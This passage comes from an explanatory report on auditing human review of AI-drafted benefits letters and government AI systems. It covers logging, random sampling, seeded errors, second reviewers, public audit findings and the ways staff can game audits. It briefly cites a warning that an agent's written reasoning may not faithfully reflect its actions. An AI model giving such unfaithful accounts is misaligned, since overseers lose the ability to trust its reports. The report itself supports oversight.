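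An office usually sees only the result. In the table, three offices each review 1,000 letters and change 20, an override rate of 2%.

| Office | Faulty drafts | Faulty drafts corrected | Correct drafts changed | Faulty drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts, careful officers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor drafts, careless officers | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Fairly good drafts, confused officers | 40 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

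A manager who saw only the 2% could not tell these offices apart. A minimum override rate would make matters worse, because officers in the first office could meet a 5% target only by changing letters that were already right. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because reviewers may reject good and bad advice alike, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did.

With generated text, an office also has to decide what counts as a change. The new contact details in Kingsland's anti-discrimination policy and the four words added to the reply to Garcia were both edits, so a simple count would record both documents as changed. An office would learn more by counting changes to amounts, dates, legal references and outcomes separately from changes to wording. It would still need to find out what reviewers should have changed.

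A change in the correction rate can justify a closer look. If the council's officers corrected 11% of referred letters in spring and 4% in autumn, the model may have improved, the trigger may be sending easier cases, or the officers may have stopped opening the files. A second officer could help distinguish between these explanations by rechecking some of the approved letters from both periods.

### Comparison with the experiments

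Nobody knows how many faulty drafts officials in Kingsland and the Washington cities saw, so no catch rate can be calculated to compare with those from the experiments. The examples are also a biased selection, because reporters look for failures and the officials who hand over complete logs may differ from those who refuse.

The examples still fit one pattern from the experiments, in which people do better when they have a specific claim and a source to check it against. Everett's employees noticed wrong percentages while working with the housing data, and noticed misread comments when they had the comments in front of them. In Kingsland, comparing the named zones with the code would have taken a few minutes, but the city had no documented AI policy requiring it. The law students in the court trial had an explicit list of requirements and found most of the defects in much longer files.

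Unlike the experimental participants, these officials had usually requested the text themselves. That can help them review it, since the person who wrote the prompt often knows the subject and the document's purpose. It can also make them less critical, because they turned to the chatbot to finish a task and every error they find prolongs it. The experiments described earlier do not separate these effects, since the researchers chose the cases and supplied the machine's output.

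The Polish figure also differs sharply from the result of the Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which professionals often ignored the model's advice. The tasks were different, and the counsellors may have agreed with many of the profiles. But the professionals could reject advice without explaining themselves to a supervisor, while the counsellors reportedly feared the consequences of overriding a profile. An experiment meant to predict what happens in a job centre would have to make disagreement burdensome for participants, for example by requiring a written report for each override.

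## Audits of triggers and reviewers

An audit of human review has to establish whether the trigger sent the right cases to a person, and whether that person examined them. If the imaginary council's trigger missed most faulty letters, even careful officers could not correct the ones they never saw. Even a perfect trigger would achieve nothing if officers signed whatever it sent them. Kingsland's chat logs and Poland's override figure were not enough to answer either question, because nobody had independently worked out which outputs were wrong.

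### What an office has to log

An auditor can reconstruct a decision only if the software saved the details at the time.

| What to log | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The documents the model received | Work out the correct award independently |
| The model's draft and the letter that went out | See what the officer changed |
| The model version and its instructions | Connect a rise in errors with an update |
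| The value of every trigger, including for letters it did not refer | Rerun the trigger with a different threshold |
| The threshold in force and who last changed it | Find out whether the office relaxed its own rule |
| When the officer opened and closed the letter, and which documents they opened | Pick out approvals that were too quick for a real check |
| The officer's decision and reason | Separate corrected amounts from changes of wording |

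Log entries for letters that are not referred for human review are easy to leave out, because no officer handles those letters. Approvals need to be recorded in as much detail as corrections. In its May 2026 checklist on human intervention, the EDPS asks institutions to record and analyse every override, but the errors that reviewers missed are in the outputs they approved.

Auditors need to know the model version because results from before an update may not describe the system after it. IMDA warns that changing one agent can have cascading effects on connected workflows, and advises organisations to define which events start a review of a change. It also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent did, so the log should also record the agent's actions.

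The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for a yearly audit. The council could log which documents the model used, provided nobody can alter or delete those documents before the audit. Copying every claimant's file into the log would create a second store of sensitive data.

Logs are useful only if someone reviews them. Staff at Queensland's transport department held 72,000 conversations with QChat, the state government's chatbot, between February 2024 and June 2025. The department had a dashboard summarising this use, but the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that the department was not using it to monitor staff or identify new risks. The department that runs QChat also kept data on unsafe content but had not shared it with the agencies using the chatbot.

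### Random checks of letters that nobody referred

The council's trigger refers 1,500 of its 10,000 letters and leaves 120 faulty ones among the other 8,500, an error rate of 1.4%. The council does not know this rate, but could estimate it by having software pick 300 of the 8,500 letters at random, much as German tax offices must do with tax returns. An auditor would then work out each award from the documents before looking at the draft, and on average would find about four faulty letters.

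With four errors in 300 letters, the 95% range for the true error rate is about 0.4% to 3.4%, so the trigger might have missed anywhere from 30 to 290 faulty letters. Even if the council knew how many errors its referred letters contained, it could conclude only that the trigger catches somewhere between half and nine-tenths of all errors. A sample of 1,200 would roughly halve the range, but at six minutes a letter, checking it would take 120 of the 150 hours officers have for review.

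Suppose instead that the auditor found no errors in the 300 letters. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct letters would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The council could therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 1%, which still allows for up to 85 faulty letters. A shortcut for this calculation, which statisticians call the rule of three, is to divide three by the number of cases checked. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, the council would need to check about 3,000 letters and find no errors.

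These figures assume that the auditor finds every error in the sample. An auditor who worked as quickly as the officers and caught only 60% would find two or three errors instead of four. If that auditor found none, the council could conclude only that the error rate was below about 1.7%, which does not rule out the actual 1.4%. If a thorough check took 15 minutes per letter, the 300 letters would take 75 hours, half of the council's review time for the year.

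The precision of a sample depends mainly on its size, not its share of the total. Under the EDPS's example of checking 10% of decision logs, the council would read 1,000 letters. An office that sent 500 letters a year would check only 50, and if all 50 were correct, its error rate could still be nearly 6%.

A good overall result can also hide a problem in a small group. If 500 of the unreferred letters concerned self-employed tenants, a sample of 300 would include about 18 of them. Even if all 18 were correct, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 15%. The EDPS recommends representative samples that can reveal different effects on different groups, and in its checklist it asks for both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

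The council could sample 100 of the 500 self-employed tenants' letters and 200 of the other 8,000, then weight the results by the size of each group. If the auditor found six errors in the first sample and two in the second, that would suggest 30 errors among the self-employed tenants' letters and 80 among the rest, or 1.3% overall. Dividing the eight errors by the 300 letters sampled would give 2.7%, about twice the right figure.

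### Seeded errors

The council can measure how well officers review by giving them draft letters with known errors. It could copy the file of a claimant with a monthly payslip, change the identifying details, and attach a draft that gives her weekly income as £325 instead of £300. An officer would receive this seeded draft among ordinary referrals. The software would block the letter from going out whatever the officer decided, record whether they corrected the income, and then tell them it was a test.

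If officers caught 12 of 20 seeded errors, their estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% range of roughly 36% to 81%. That uncertainty affects which letters are worth referring. For an error that would cost a claimant £400, a £6 review is worthwhile above a 4.2% chance of error at a 36% catch rate, and above 1.9% at an 81% catch rate. If officers caught 60 of 100 seeded errors, the range would narrow to about 50–70%. Reviewing 100 seeded letters would take ten hours, much less time than a large random check.

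The result applies only to the kinds of error the council seeds. The council would learn little from twenty drafts with payslip errors about whether officers notice a missing hospital letter. It should include errors found through random checks and appeals, but it cannot seed a kind of error that nobody has discovered.

Airport security offers an established precedent in Threat Image Projection, which adds realistic but fictional threats to X-ray images of bags at unpredictable intervals. Screeners have to respond to each one, and they learn immediately whether they found or missed it. The EDPS describes the method and recommends it for keeping operators attentive and giving them feedback, but reports no catch rates.

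In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016), Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez examined four months of airport records. Screeners found a smaller share of the threats inserted as tests on longer shifts with many bags to check, and on these busy shifts their performance began to fall within the first ten minutes. The result supports limits on both workload and shift length. An airport could not get this result from real threats, because they are far too rare and nobody counts the ones screeners miss.

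A benefits office could not collect this evidence as quickly, because each officer could complete far fewer tests. A screener looks at a bag for seconds, while an officer may need several minutes to compare a letter with the file. The ten-minute figure may also not apply to paperwork, because searching an image is a different task from checking a calculation.

Seeding errors can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. Twenty seeded errors would make little difference to the council's referred queue, where about one letter in five is already faulty. If officers read every letter, only one in 25 would contain an error. Seeding enough errors to double that rate might make officers more alert, which is good for claimants, but officers might catch a smaller share of errors if the seeding stopped.

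Letters seeded in an officer's queue do not test the trigger. To test it, the council could enter an invented claim, with a monthly payslip and an otherwise ordinary file, at the start of the process. The council would then learn whether the model made the error, whether the trigger referred the draft and whether the officer corrected it.

### Second reviewers and response times

A second officer can help audit real letters whose faults nobody knows in advance. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first's decision, from parallel review, in which neither sees the other's decision. Parallel review is better for an audit because the second officer cannot defer to the first. In its checklist, the EDPS also asks institutions to document how often reviewers disagree and to have a procedure for resolving disputes.

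The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose two officers separately check the same 300 referred letters. Each finds 34 faulty letters, including 20 that both found. The first officer found 20 of the second officer's 34, which suggests a catch rate of about 59%. If the first officer's 34 are about 59% of all the faulty letters, the total is about 58. Together the officers found 48, so both missed about ten.

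This calculation assumes that the errors one officer misses are no harder than average for the other to catch. If neither officer converts monthly pay correctly, payslip errors will be missing from both counts, and both officers will seem better than they are. Planting a few payslip errors would reveal the shared weakness.

Response times take almost no effort to collect. An officer who approved a letter after 15 seconds probably did not compare it with the payslip, but one who kept it open for ten minutes may have been on the phone about another claim. A record of which documents the officer opened is somewhat better evidence of checking, although an officer can open a payslip without reading it. The council could use both records to choose approvals for a second officer to recheck.

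### The European checklist and Singapore's indicators

The EDPS brings several of these methods together in its checklist for EU institutions. It describes the checklist as a tool for self-assessment, not a test of legal compliance. An institution would:

- set a maximum workload for each shift and give operators no other tasks while they oversee a system;
- inject anomalies regularly, when this would not harm operators' performance or affect individuals, and record how accurately and quickly operators respond;
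- sample decision logs at a set rate;
- arrange internal audits of those logs and an independent audit that covers the operators as well as the software;
- test periodically how operators decide without the system.

The last of these would show whether officers can still calculate a claimant's income themselves. An officer who cannot is unlikely to notice a wrong figure in a draft.

The checklist also calls for managers to regularly receive performance indicators such as the error detection rate. It sets no minimum for that rate and no figure for the maximum workload, so an institution could adopt every item while its operators handled 200 letters a shift and caught one error in ten. If each letter takes six minutes to review, an operator can review 70 in a seven-hour shift. The institution would also need a rule for letters above the limit, since releasing them unread would bypass human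 review.

The framework for AI agents from Singapore's IMDA suggests three indicators for auditing the people who approve an agent's actions. A low override rate may signal rubber-stamping, although it may also mean that the drafts are good. A short response time may signal automation bias or fatigue. Organisations can also use data analysis to find "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'.

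All three indicators measure how reviewers behave without comparing their decisions with a known right answer. If every officer at the council approved letters without reading them, nobody would be an outlier. An officer who then began to open the payslips would stand out for taking longer and changing more letters. The indicators can help an auditor decide where to look, but the auditor would need seeded errors or independent rechecks to find out who was right.

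The same difficulty affects an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS reports that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, but that figure alone does not show how many of those recommendations were wrong.

### What public auditors found in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed official figures on human review come from the Queensland Audit Office. Queensland uses roadside cameras and image-recognition software to detect drivers who are holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt properly. In 2024, the software made 208.4 million assessments and excluded 98.7% of them from human review. The supplier's staff reviewed the remaining 2.7 million. The state revenue office then reviewed possible offences again before issuing any fine.

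Queensland issued about 114,000 fines, roughly one for every 24 assessments that the company's staff reviewed, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The software can assess the same photograph more than once. There would have been many more fines if the reviewers had approved everything, but these totals do not show how many fines were wrong or how many offences the software discarded. The transport department could examine both in its weekly audits and quarterly performance reviews.

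Queensland can reasonably let its software discard doubtful cases because a discarded photograph usually benefits the driver. The same setting would do more harm in a benefits office, where a missed case may leave a tenant short of rent.

In February 2025, Australia's national auditor, the ANAO, published a report on the Australian Taxation Office. The tax office had 43 of its own AI models in production in May 2024. In August, 74% of its models in production lacked completed data ethics assessments. InnovationAus, a technology news site, reports in *ATO building AI models without specific governance policies* that the office did not adequately monitor its 14 newest models. Some of these act as triggers by flagging possible non-compliance for review. Without adequate monitoring, the tax office could not tell whether they were still flagging the right cases.

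The auditor has also proposed an audit of automated decisions at Centrelink, the welfare service involved in Robodebt. ANAO's *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making* would examine, among other questions, whether these decisions are "subject to suitable quality assurance processes". A thorough answer would require evidence about individual decisions, not just a description of the procedures.

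The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. Four said their use had no requirements that matched the department's principles for responsible AI.

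The same auditor found gaps in the inventory of AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses in the inventory in June 2025. Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts* reports that the inventory omitted several AI tools that officials said they had contracted for to help build criminal cases. An auditor who samples decisions from an incomplete inventory cannot select any from the systems it omits.

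A separate watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, came closer to auditing a trigger. Its May 2025 report, summarised by the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, reviewed how the IRS selects returns for examination. A high percentage of the selected returns needed no change in tax, and the inspector general concluded that the IRS could use examination results to improve its AI models. The IRS can identify false alarms from those results, but to find returns the models missed, it would also have to examine some unselected returns at random.

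Official statements about oversight also need checking. Australia's information regulator reviewed how agencies disclose automated decisions and found one that said it did not use AI without human oversight. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that this agency used automated decision-making to calculate fees in its online portal. The agency's statement could still be true if the calculator followed fixed rules and did not count as AI, but that distinction would be little help to someone charged the wrong fee.

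In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) advises the audit and risk committees of public bodies. It lists human oversight of automated decisions among possible safeguards, and suggests asking whether the organisation is identifying and reducing the risk of overreliance on automation. It does not suggest asking how many errors reviewers catch. A committee could add that question, and ask how many seeded errors or independent rechecks the answer is based on.

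These findings are much more about missing assessments, monitoring and records than about reviewers' performance. None includes a catch rate for reviewers or an estimate of how many cases a trigger missed.

### Gaming, surveillance and changed thresholds

Staff and managers may adapt to whatever an audit measures. If the council rewarded officers only for catching seeded errors, an officer could score 100% by rejecting every draft. The council should therefore also seed some correct letters and count how many of them officers wrongly reject or change. An officer could also meet a minimum reading time by leaving a letter open without reading it.

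Managers have their own reasons to want a high catch rate, and they could get one by seeding obvious errors, such as a pensioner with a weekly income of £1,300. Someone outside the team should choose the errors and keep them secret until officers have reviewed the letters. The council would also need to vary the test files, because officers will tell one another about any invented claimant who keeps appearing.

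These audits also put staff under close surveillance. The software would record how long each officer spent on every letter, which documents they opened and which tests they failed. Officers who feared discipline might change correct letters to appear careful. The EDPS argues that when an operator misses a problem, the organisation should examine workload, procedures and software design before blaming the individual.

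Small samples are another reason for restraint. If an officer caught two of five seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 5% to 85%, so the council could not fairly rank that officer against a colleague who caught four. The council could tell staff in advance that it seeds errors and publish only combined results. But combined results might hide a careless officer, who can harm many claimants. If an officer scores poorly, the council should therefore recheck more of their letters before drawing any conclusion.

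Managers can also shorten a queue by raising the threshold for referral. Suppose the council's manager quietly cuts referrals from 1,500 to 1,000 letters a year, and the number of referred letters with errors falls from 280 to 240. The trigger now seems more accurate, because the share of referred letters with errors has risen from 19% to 24%. But the number of faulty letters sent without review has also risen, from 120 to 160.

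A random check of 300 unreferred letters would probably not reveal the change, because the expected number of errors would rise only from about four to about five. An auditor would see the change immediately if the log recorded each new threshold, who approved it and how long the queue was at the time. The auditor could then use the stored trigger values to list the 500 letters that would have been referred under the old threshold. About 40 of these would be faulty, so a check of 100 of them should find about eight.
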